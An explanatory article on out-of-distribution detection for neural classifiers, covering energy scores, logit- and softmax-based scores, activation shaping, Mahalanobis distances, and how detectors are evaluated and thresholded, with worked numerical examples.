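# Energy scores and feature-space detectors for out-of-distribution inputs: when each works and how to combine them

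## What is a novelty detector, and how is it judged?

A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Inputs from the same source as those examples are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection is the task of recognising OOD inputs so that a person or a more cautious system can handle them. Deep-learning researchers began studying the problem seriously around 2016, mostly for safety, because a network that reads medical scans or steers a car will eventually receive a kind of input that its training set lacked.

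*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of what goes wrong when a network trained to tell cats from dogs is shown an aeroplane. The network has one output for "cat", one for "dog" and none for anything else. A final step, the softmax function, turns the two raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. If the raw outputs are 6 for cat and 1 for dog, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. A low probability for the winning class would have served as a warning, but nothing in the training guarantees one. The network learned whichever visual features separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane can have some of those features without looking like either animal.

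A novelty detector, or OOD detector, is a separate check that gives each input one number for how unlike the training data it seems. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for such detectors, defines a detector by a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. The detector flags the input $x$ when $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and lets it pass otherwise. Strictly, novelty detection has a single "normal" class, open-set recognition has several, and anomaly detection allows for anomalies already in the training set, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers use the names interchangeably.

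### Encoder and head

A typical neural classifier has two parts. The encoder, $e$, is every layer before the last. It turns the input $x$ into a long list of numbers called the penultimate features, $z = e(x)$. The head is the last layer. It multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, $f(x) = Wz + b$. The results are the logits, one number per class, which were the "raw outputs" in the cat-and-dog example. The softmax is applied to the logits.

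Feature-based detectors, such as the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, measure how far $z$ lies from the features of the training examples. Logit-based detectors use only the logits $f(x)$. They include the energy score, which condenses all the logits into one number, and the field's oldest baseline, the maximum softmax probability, which flags an input when even its top class gets a low probability. All of these detectors are post-hoc, so an engineer can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

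According to Li and colleagues, feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and logit-based detectors test whether the network is uncertain which of its labels to assign. Neither is quite the same as testing whether the input came from a different distribution, which is the question of interest. Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. That is a strong verdict on methods that often do respectably on benchmarks, but the mismatch is real and explains many of the failures of both families.

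### New classes, changed conditions and attacks

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, sort the inputs that researchers count as OOD into three kinds.

- **Novelty**, which other authors call semantic shift: the input belongs to a class that the classifier does not have, like the aeroplane. The classifier cannot be right.
- **Covariate shift**: the class is a known one but the conditions have changed, through blur, rain, a faulty sensor or a different hospital's scanner. A right answer still exists.
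- **Adversarial attack**: someone has altered the input, often imperceptibly, to make the classifier fail with high confidence.

Benchmarks divide new classes into near-OOD, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which plainly differ. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, Zhang and colleagues used other photographs of objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to sort datasets by resemblance, so they labelled a dataset near-OOD if existing detectors did badly on it and far-OOD if they did better. Detectors therefore score lower on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly because of how the sets were labelled.

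Covariate shift is harder to score, because researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag it. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because it is still a dog, so a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. Guérin and colleagues include blurred images among their OOD sets, so flagging them counts as a success. The same behaviour can therefore be scored in opposite ways in different papers. A detector that works well on one kind of shift also may not work well on others. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) compares three detectors that all separate ImageNet photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, and finds that their effectiveness varies on other kinds of shift. It also notes that few studies try to detect new classes and adversarial attacks together.

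An input can be novel, misclassified or malicious, and these are separate properties. The aeroplane is novel and misclassified but not malicious. An odd but genuine photograph of a dog that the network labels "cat" is misclassified but not novel. An adversarial image is malicious whether or not it fools the network, and it may look to a person exactly like an ordinary training picture.

Novel inputs are not always misclassified. Guérin and colleagues gave a network CIFAR-10 images at rising brightness, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. A detector that rejects everything at factor 2 therefore rejects about four correct answers for each error it stops. They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every OOD input and no ID input, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. Even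 when the OOD inputs were all new classes, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because classifiers also make errors on ID inputs. For example, a classifier that is right on 93% of ordinary inputs makes 107 errors on 100 ordinary inputs and 100 from new classes, and the perfect detector misses the seven errors on ordinary inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* therefore proposes judging detectors on errors directly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to camera-based aircraft landing, also calls OOD detection at best "a rough proxy" for model errors. Most of the literature still measures novelty, so its figures show how well a detector separates two datasets, not how much safer it makes the classifier.

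### Two measures, worked through on forty scores

Suppose someone tests a detector on 20 ID and 20 OOD inputs, and it gives each input a whole-number score from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning more novel. The scores are invented.

| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Pairing every OOD input with every ID input gives 400 pairs. The OOD input scores higher in 365 of them, the two tie in 22, and the ID input scores higher in 13. This gives 376 out of 400, an AUROC of 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold. It is also the same whichever group a paper calls "positive",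 since "the OOD input looks more novel" and "the ID input looks more normal" are the same event.

FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at the single threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, and its value depends on which group counts as positive. One convention treats ID inputs as positive and sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them. In the table, that means accepting scores up to 4, which admits 19 of the 20 ID inputs but also five of the 20 OOD inputs, for an FPR@95 of 25%. The other convention treats OOD inputs as positive and sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of them. That means flagging scores of 3 and above, which catches 19 of the 20 OOD inputs but also flags seven of the 20 ID inputs, so the same detector has an FPR@95 of 35%.

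Both conventions are in wide use. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), who proposed the energy score for this purpose in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, hold ID acceptance at 95%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, hold OOD detection at 95%. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complained that papers cite one another's figures while switching between the two conventions without explanation. They proposed the labels FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD, according to which group counts as positive, but few others seem to have adopted them. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID as positive, but version 1.5 of the same benchmark treats OOD as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, names OOD the positive class but measures the false-positive rate with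 95% of ID data correctly classified. Read literally, that rate would always be 5%, so the reported number is presumably the share of OOD inputs accepted.

Because of this confusion, some published FPR@95 figures can't be meaningfully compared. For the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report an average FPR@95 of 51.0%, while Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9%. Yet Liu and colleagues report a slightly better AUROC for the same baseline, 90.9% against 89.3%. The two teams also used different OOD test sets, so the convention may not explain the whole gap in FPR@95.

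The value for guessing also differs between the measures. A detector that scores inputs at random accepts OOD and ID inputs at the same rate, so its FPR@95 is about 95%, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out. With ID acceptance at 95%, Li and colleagues found that logit-based detectors on 14 ImageNet models accepted more than 60% of OOD inputs on average, which is better than chance. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the figure for sentence pairs from a different dataset was above 95%, which is no better than chance.

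### Setting the threshold from ordinary data

Whoever deploys a detector has to pick one threshold, usually without any examples of the novel inputs it will face. Liu and colleagues describe the standard method, which is to choose the threshold so that a high fraction of ID data passes. For example, one could score 1,000 ordinary inputs that the classifier did not train on, sort the scores, and put the threshold just above the 950th. About 5% of future ordinary inputs will then raise a false alarm, provided that they resemble the 1,000.

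This procedure controls the false-alarm rate but not the catch rate. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) cites results from the OpenOOD benchmark in which detectors with such thresholds accepted between 60% and 96% of OOD inputs as ordinary, and that share can change with the kind of novelty. The false-alarm rate can also vary after deployment. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different classes, so a deployment that sees more inputs from the classes with high rates will have more false alarms. Small samples add further error. In the table above, a single ID input sets the 95% threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* argues that finite test sets can make both AUROC and FPR@95 look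 too good, and proposes more conservative versions.

A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but not how to find it. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested ways to choose a threshold on 24 combinations of dataset, network and detector, each against nine threats: three sets of new classes, three covariate shifts and three attacks. Their detectors had to reject the classifier's errors, so even ordinary labelled data contained some examples to reject. Thresholds tuned with samples of the actual threat did best. When such samples were unavailable, adding a pool of other threats to the tuning data did not help overall. Compared with the best method that used ID data alone, it was worse on one summary measure and no different on another. For unknown threats, Dang and colleagues recommend using only ID data and picking the threshold that best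 balances errors rejected against correct answers kept. This method also beat the customary rule of accepting 95% on balanced measures. Real threats are not known in advance, so published results that rely on a threshold tuned to the test threat are probably too optimistic.

### When novel inputs are rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% is modest when half the inputs are novel, but when novel inputs are rare, it can make most alerts wrong. On a test set where half the inputs are novel, the detector in the table, with its threshold at 5, raises 16 alerts, of which 15 are right. On a stream of 10,000 inputs of which 1% are novel, it catches 75 of the 100 novel inputs but also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Only 13% of its alerts are then right. Catching all 100 novel inputs would raise that figure only to 17%. Reducing false alarms would help more, but the false-alarm rate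 would have to drop from 5% to about 0.8% for half the alerts to be right.

The share of alerts that are right is the precision. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are novel, TPR the fraction of novel inputs caught and FPR the fraction of ordinary inputs flagged, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

AUROC does not depend on $\pi$, so a high AUROC does not rule out this problem. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common measure, depends on $\pi$ only through the mix of ID and OOD inputs in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ID inputs, a far higher share of OOD inputs than most deployed systems would receive.

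A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alerts when the inputs it is meant to catch are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows this in a related problem, detecting when an attacker has taken over an AI system that acts through software tools. With 2% of runs under attack and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.936 did better, but fewer than one in four of its alerts were correct. Precision also depended on the mix of harmless runs, because several detectors flagged the harmless runs that most resemble attacks more often than the plainly benign ones.

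The base rate can matter more than the choice between detectors that look similar on a balanced test. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, calculates a precision of 0.13 for an ensemble when 1% of images are synthetic. A rival detector with a false-positive rate 9.4 times lower reached 0.57.

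## How does the energy score work?

The formula for the energy score is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $K$ is the number of classes, $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that controls how much the largest logit dominates the sum. Because of the minus sign, large logits give a low energy, and the detector flags inputs with high energy. Many papers plot $-E(x)$ instead, so a higher number means a more ordinary input.

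As $T$ approaches zero, the energy approaches minus the largest logit. When $T$ is very large, the energy ranks inputs by their average logit. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher ones separated ordinary from novel images less well. They recommend $T = 1$, which leaves no temperature to tune.

### What the softmax discards

At $T = 1$ the energy has a simple relation to the maximum softmax probability. Write $f_{\max}$ for the largest logit and $p_{\max}$ for the probability that the softmax gives to that class. Then

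$$\log p_{\max} = \log \frac{e^{f_{\max}}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}} = f_{\max} - \log \sum_k e^{f_k} = f_{\max} + E.$$

Adding 5 to every logit raises $f_{\max}$ by 5 and lowers $E$ by 5, so their sum stays the same. The softmax also stays the same because it depends only on the differences between logits.

The aeroplane that the cat-and-dog network called a cat had logits of 6 and 1. Suppose that a real photograph of a cat gets 11 and 6. The gap is 5 in both cases, so both images get a softmax probability of 99.3%, and no threshold on that probability could separate them. Their energies differ, at −6.01 for the aeroplane and −11.01 for the cat, so an energy threshold of −8 would separate them.

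Liu and colleagues compare two images scored by a network trained on CIFAR-10, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Their top softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Ordinary inputs tend to have a larger top logit and a lower energy, and these two differences partly cancel in the softmax.

In 2020, the energy score was a clear improvement over softmax at one threshold. With 95% of CIFAR-10 images accepted, switching to energy took 18 percentage points off the share of novel images accepted, bringing it to 33%. Average AUROC rose by only about one point, and it fell on two of the six test sets. Those results are now dated, but the identity holds for any classifier with a softmax. The score is limited because it is computed only from the logits, so an input with normal logits gets a normal energy, however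 strange its features are.

### Why training lowers the energy of familiar inputs

Ordinary classifier training does not mention energy. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an example with correct class $y$ is

$$-\log p_y = -f_y + \log \sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

Each training step raises the correct logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. Liu and colleagues argue that the correct class usually dominates the sum inside the energy, so raising its logit lowers the energy of the training example.

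The argument holds for most examples, but not all. The pushes up and down on the logits add to zero, so the energy falls only when the correct logit carries more weight in the sum than the others do on average. A correct-class probability above one half guarantees this. If the network is confidently wrong, the training step lowers the dominant logit and raises the energy. A well-trained network gets most of its training examples right, so their energy mostly falls.

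That tendency does not make the energy a probability density, a measure of how common each kind of input is. Liu and colleagues describe the energy as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". In an energy-based model, the density is $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over every possible input. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nobody can compute this sum over all possible images. Classifier training does not involve estimating $Z$ or evaluating the energy of inputs outside the training set.

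A deeper problem is that the training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits shifts its energy but leaves the softmax unchanged. Since the constant can differ between inputs, the energies could be put in any order without changing any prediction or the loss. Trained networks tend to give familiar inputs low energy, but this is not guaranteed.

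A real density might not help much. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) trained energy-based models to estimate density and found that on most datasets they had no inherent advantage over other density estimators. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates in-distribution images from random pixel noise. Such a classifier need not be good at separating one kind of photograph from another. In their tests, a density model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 7% against house numbers, which means it nearly always rated house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images.

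*TriScore* (2026) describes a more practical flaw. Some classes get larger logits than others on ordinary data, even when the evidence for them is no stronger, so the energy partly depends on which class an input resembles. *TriScore* proposes subtracting each class's average logit on ordinary data before computing the energy.

### The maximum logit and generalised entropy

The energy can also be split into the largest logit and a remainder:

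$$E = -(f_{\max} + R), \qquad R = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq \max} e^{f_k - f_{\max}}\Big).$$

$R$ is close to zero when one class dominates and reaches $\log K$ when all classes tie. The earlier identity becomes $\log p_{\max} = -R$. The softmax score therefore uses only $R$, the maximum-logit score uses only $f_{\max}$, and the energy score adds the two. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) notes, the other logits enter the softmax and energy scores with opposite signs, so large runner-up logits make an input look more novel under the softmax score and less novel under the energy score. In the paper's tests, the best of the three scores varied with the network architecture.

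In practice $R$ is usually small. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that in a ResNet-50 (a common image network) trained on ImageNet, the largest logit made up on average 97.6% of the negative energy for ordinary images and 92.3% for novel ones. The energy and the maximum logit will therefore often rank inputs alike.

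Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit because softmax confidence works poorly when many classes look alike. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a dog but could be any of ten breeds, each with a logit of 10. The softmax gives the top breed only 10%, which makes the photograph look novel. The maximum logit is still 10, as it would be if the breed were obvious.

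On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are distinct, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC only from 90.1% to 90.2%. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%, but much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs. On scenes from new classes, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%. In a separate test on photographs with several labels each, the average logit did about as well as guessing, while the maximum logit exceeded 90%. This fits the energy score's poor results at high temperatures.

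Generalised entropy (GEN) takes the opposite approach and uses nothing but the softmax probabilities. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, designed it for commercial models whose owners reveal only those probabilities. It sorts them from largest to smallest and computes

$$G_\gamma = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m^{\gamma}(1 - p_m)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

over the top $M$ classes, with a higher value taken as a sign of novelty. A small $\gamma$ makes the score sensitive to slight departures from certainty. Suppose two inputs each get 99% for their top class, but the last 1% goes to a single rival in one case and is split evenly among ten in the other. Their maximum softmax probabilities are equal. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $G$ is 1.26 for the first and 5.64 for the second. The same sensitivity explains the cut-off at $M$: a class with a one-in-a-million probability still adds 0.25, so hundreds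 of meaningless tiny probabilities could swamp the rest.

GEN cannot separate the cat from the aeroplane because their probabilities are identical. Yet on one ImageNet network, it separated ordinary images from a varied set of novel ones better than the energy did, with an AUROC of 94.7% against 91.2%. Losing the size of the logits is therefore only one problem with the maximum softmax probability, which also ignores how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which also ignores their overall size.

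### Changing the features before computing the energy

Activation shaping changes the penultimate features that produce the logits but keeps the same energy formula. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reports that novel images tend to activate a few features of a ResNet-50 very strongly. The head can turn these activations into a large logit, and so into a misleadingly low energy. ReAct therefore caps every feature at a limit $c$, replacing $z_j$ with $\min(z_j, c)$. The limit is usually the 90th percentile of feature activations on ordinary data.

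ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), sets the smaller features to zero and multiplies the larger ones by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of those it keeps. Oddly, ASH and ReAct both work, even though ReAct limits the largest features and ASH amplifies them.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, resolved the puzzle by testing ASH's two steps separately. Removing small features made detection worse, and scaling made it better. Scaling helps because ordinary inputs spread their activation over many features, so the largest features hold a smaller share of the total, which makes $r$ larger and increases the logits more. Their method, SCALE, multiplies all the features by $e^r$ and removes none.

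An invented example with four features shows the difference. The winning class's logit is the sum of the features, and the two inputs start with the same sum. ReAct caps each feature at 1.3, and the other methods treat only the largest feature as "large".

| Step before the energy | Logit, ordinary input (1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8) | Logit, novel input (3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
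| ReAct | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Removal of small features only | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| ASH | 28.2 | 11.0 |
| SCALE | 86.8 | 13.0 |

Removing activations without scaling gives the novel input a larger logit than the in-distribution input, when it should be smaller. The scaling in ASH more than corrects this, and SCALE avoids the problem because it removes no activations.

For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report that ReAct raised the energy score's average AUROC from 86.2% to 93.0%, but capping at the 65th percentile instead of the 90th reduced it to 74.1%. The cap also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, though classifying with the original features and using the capped ones only for detection avoids this loss. SCALE multiplies every feature by the same factor, so the largest logit stays the largest, at least if the head's added constants are zero. The scaling also makes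 the remainder $R$ negligible. Kim and colleagues found that after a version of this scaling, the largest logit made up more than 99% of the negative energy on nearly every network they measured, so the final score is in effect a rescaled maximum logit.

How well these methods work depends on the network's design. A ResNet's last features are never negative, because it replaces negative values with zero. Transformers also have negative features, which cancel positive ones in the sums that define $r$. Kim and colleagues show that on two transformers $r$ does not separate ordinary from novel images and can be larger for the novel ones. *CORE* (2026) reports that ASH falls to near chance on a transformer trained on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues repair SCALE by computing $r$ from the features' absolute values.

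### Training the energy with outliers

All the methods so far leave the trained classifier's weights as they are. Liu and colleagues also proposed fine-tuning the network so that ordinary inputs have low energy and novel ones high energy. This requires auxiliary outliers, a collection of unlabelled images from outside the classifier's task. To the usual cross-entropy loss they add a penalty, weighted by 0.1:

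$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data, and $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are margins. The best values for CIFAR-10 were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. With these margins, an ordinary image with an energy of −11 is 12 above its margin and adds a penalty of $12^2 = 144$. An outlier with an energy of −7 is 2 below its margin and adds $2^2 = 4$. The penalty is zero once ordinary images are below −23 and outliers are above −5.

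Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a perfectly trained network would do under this loss. Adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities, so the network can minimise the penalty without giving up any classification performance. Let $q$ be the probability that an input $x$ from the training mixture is an ordinary example and not an outlier. The expected penalty at $x$, for an energy between the margins, is

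$$q\,(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1 - q)\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$E^* = q\, m_{\text{in}} + (1 - q)\, m_{\text{out}}.$$

The best energy, $E^*$, is an average of the two margins, weighted by the probability $q$ that the input is ordinary. With margins of −23 and −5, an input that is equally likely to be ordinary or an outlier gets −14, and one that is 90% likely to be ordinary gets −21.2. Since $E^*$ falls as $q$ rises, it ranks inputs exactly as an ideal two-class classifier trained to separate ordinary data from the training outliers would. The proof applies to the ideal optimum, which a real network only approximates, but the two approaches performed similarly in experiments.

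It follows that energy fine-tuning should help most when the novelties resemble the outliers used in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from OpenImages, a large, varied photograph collection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network accepted only 1.4% of unseen OpenImages images. But it accepted 65.6% of images from CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs of different classes, while an ordinary classifier scored by softmax confidence accepted 60.4%. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 89.6% to 76.9%. The network that Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned on 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR's own images, accepted only 30.0% of CIFAR-100 images. The two networks also differed in other training details, but the gap is in the direction the proof suggests.

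Varied training outliers need not closely resemble those seen at test time. The network trained with OpenImages also accepted 10.4% of house numbers, compared with 47.9% for the ordinary classifier, and almost no celebrity portraits. A narrow set of outliers generalizes much less well. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a two-class discriminator with house numbers as the only outliers, it rejected every unseen house number but accepted 77% of CIFAR-100 images and all of the random pixel noise. When the training outliers may be unrepresentative, they recommend multiplying the discriminator's probability by the classifier's confidence in its top class.

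## How do Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors work?

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors use a network's features before the head reduces them to logits. The head turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and 512 features into ten logits in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

### Distance to the nearest class mean

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis detector. It works in three steps:

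1. Compute the features $z$ of every training example and average them within each class. This gives one mean, $\mu_c$, per class.
2. Subtract from each example's features the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all these differences. The matrix records how much each feature varies around its class mean and which features vary together.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

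$$M(x) = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

The detector treats a large $M$ as a sign of novelty. Without $\Sigma^{-1}$, the formula would give the ordinary squared Euclidean distance. Including $\Sigma^{-1}$ lets displacements of the same length count differently depending on their direction.

Suppose that there are only two features, each with a variance of 5, and that they tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 4. Two inputs lie at $(3, 3)$ and $(3, -3)$ from the nearest class mean. A ruler puts both at a distance of 4.2. The matrices are

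$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the squared Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 18. Neither input is unusual in either feature alone, since 3 is only about 1.3 standard deviations. The input at $(3, -3)$ scores nine times higher because one feature is high while the other is low, which is rare in the training data.

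Lee and colleagues justified the distance with a model in which each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share one covariance. Under that model, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax over linear outputs. They therefore suggested that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. That doesn't follow, because other distributions lead to the same softmax, but the algebra shows what the distance adds. Up to a constant, the log density of class $c$ is

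$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The term $-\tfrac{1}{2}z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, so it can detect unusual feature values that don't affect which class the network chooses. When Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution inputs, the distance had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the maximum softmax probability.

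### Why low-variance directions matter so much

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions in feature space along which the training differences are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue $\lambda_d$ is the variance along direction $d$. If $l_d$ is how far the input lies from the class mean in that direction, the squared distance becomes a simple sum over all $D$ directions:

$$(z - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}.$$

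In the two-feature example, the variance is 9 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$. One input lies along each direction, both with $l^2 = 18$, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are $18/9 = 2$ and $18/1 = 18$.

Because of the division by variance, each direction adds about 1 to the sum for an ordinary input, whether its variance is large or small. A displacement of 0.1 is tiny next to features that vary by whole units, but it adds 100 along a direction with a variance of 0.0001.

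Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined these directions in a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 512 features. A simple classifier that used only the nine directions with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, as good as one that used all 512. A classifier that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. But a distance over those 503 directions detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.9%, the same as the distance over all 512. Both distances ignored class labels and were measured from the mean of the whole training set, yet they matched Lee and colleagues' version. With class means but only the top nine directions, the AUROC fell to 88.1%.

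The detector therefore detected images of house numbers mostly through variation that the classifier barely uses. Its success also did not depend on the classes actually sharing a covariance, an assumption that Kamoi and Kobayashi consider implausible.

### Subtracting a background distance

The same directions can obscure the difference when novel inputs are more similar to the training data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 images lay farther out than the CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, which contributed a large part of the total distance. The AUROC was only 75.0%.

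For example, suppose 500 directions carry no information about novelty. If the features are Gaussian, these directions add 500 on average to the squared Mahalanobis distance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 500} \approx 32$ across inputs. A novel image that adds 20 in the informative directions would be hard to tell from an ordinary image whose distance is slightly high by chance.

The Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance, $M_0$, which measures how far the input lies from the mean of the whole training set:

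$$M_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c \big[ M_c(x) - M_0(x) \big].$$

Here $M_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$, and $M_0$ uses a covariance matrix computed without class labels. In directions where the classes do not differ, the two covariances nearly agree, so the two distances cancel. In directions that separate the classes, the overall variance is much larger than the variance within a class, so $M_0$ is small and subtracting it leaves most of $M_c$.

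For the CIFAR-100 network, the subtraction raised the AUROC to 81.1%. Across three benchmarks with networks trained from scratch, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 15.8 points. The largest gain was on genomic sequences, where the original distance scored 53.1%, close to chance. Even with the subtraction, the distance beat the maximum softmax probability, the oldest baseline, by only 0.4 to 2.5 points, so the subtraction mostly helped it catch up to that baseline.

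Gains were less consistent when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned networks pre-trained on large datasets. On a vision transformer separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, the original distance did slightly better, 94.4% against 93.1%. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes many of the features that the classes share, which leaves less to subtract. The genomics network was an exception, with its score rising from 55.9% to 72.0%.

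The relative distance was also more stable during training. Between steps 50,000 and 500,000, the test accuracy of the genomics network trained from scratch rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the original distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy. An engineer who picks the most accurate checkpoint may therefore pick one on which the original distance works badly.

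### Normalizing the length of the features

Relative Mahalanobis still assumes Gaussian classes with a common covariance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested that assumption using the length of the feature vector, $\lVert z \rVert$. In a high-dimensional Gaussian class, the squared length should stay close to the sum of the variances plus $\lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$. In SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, the lengths varied much more than the Gaussian model predicts, both within and between classes.

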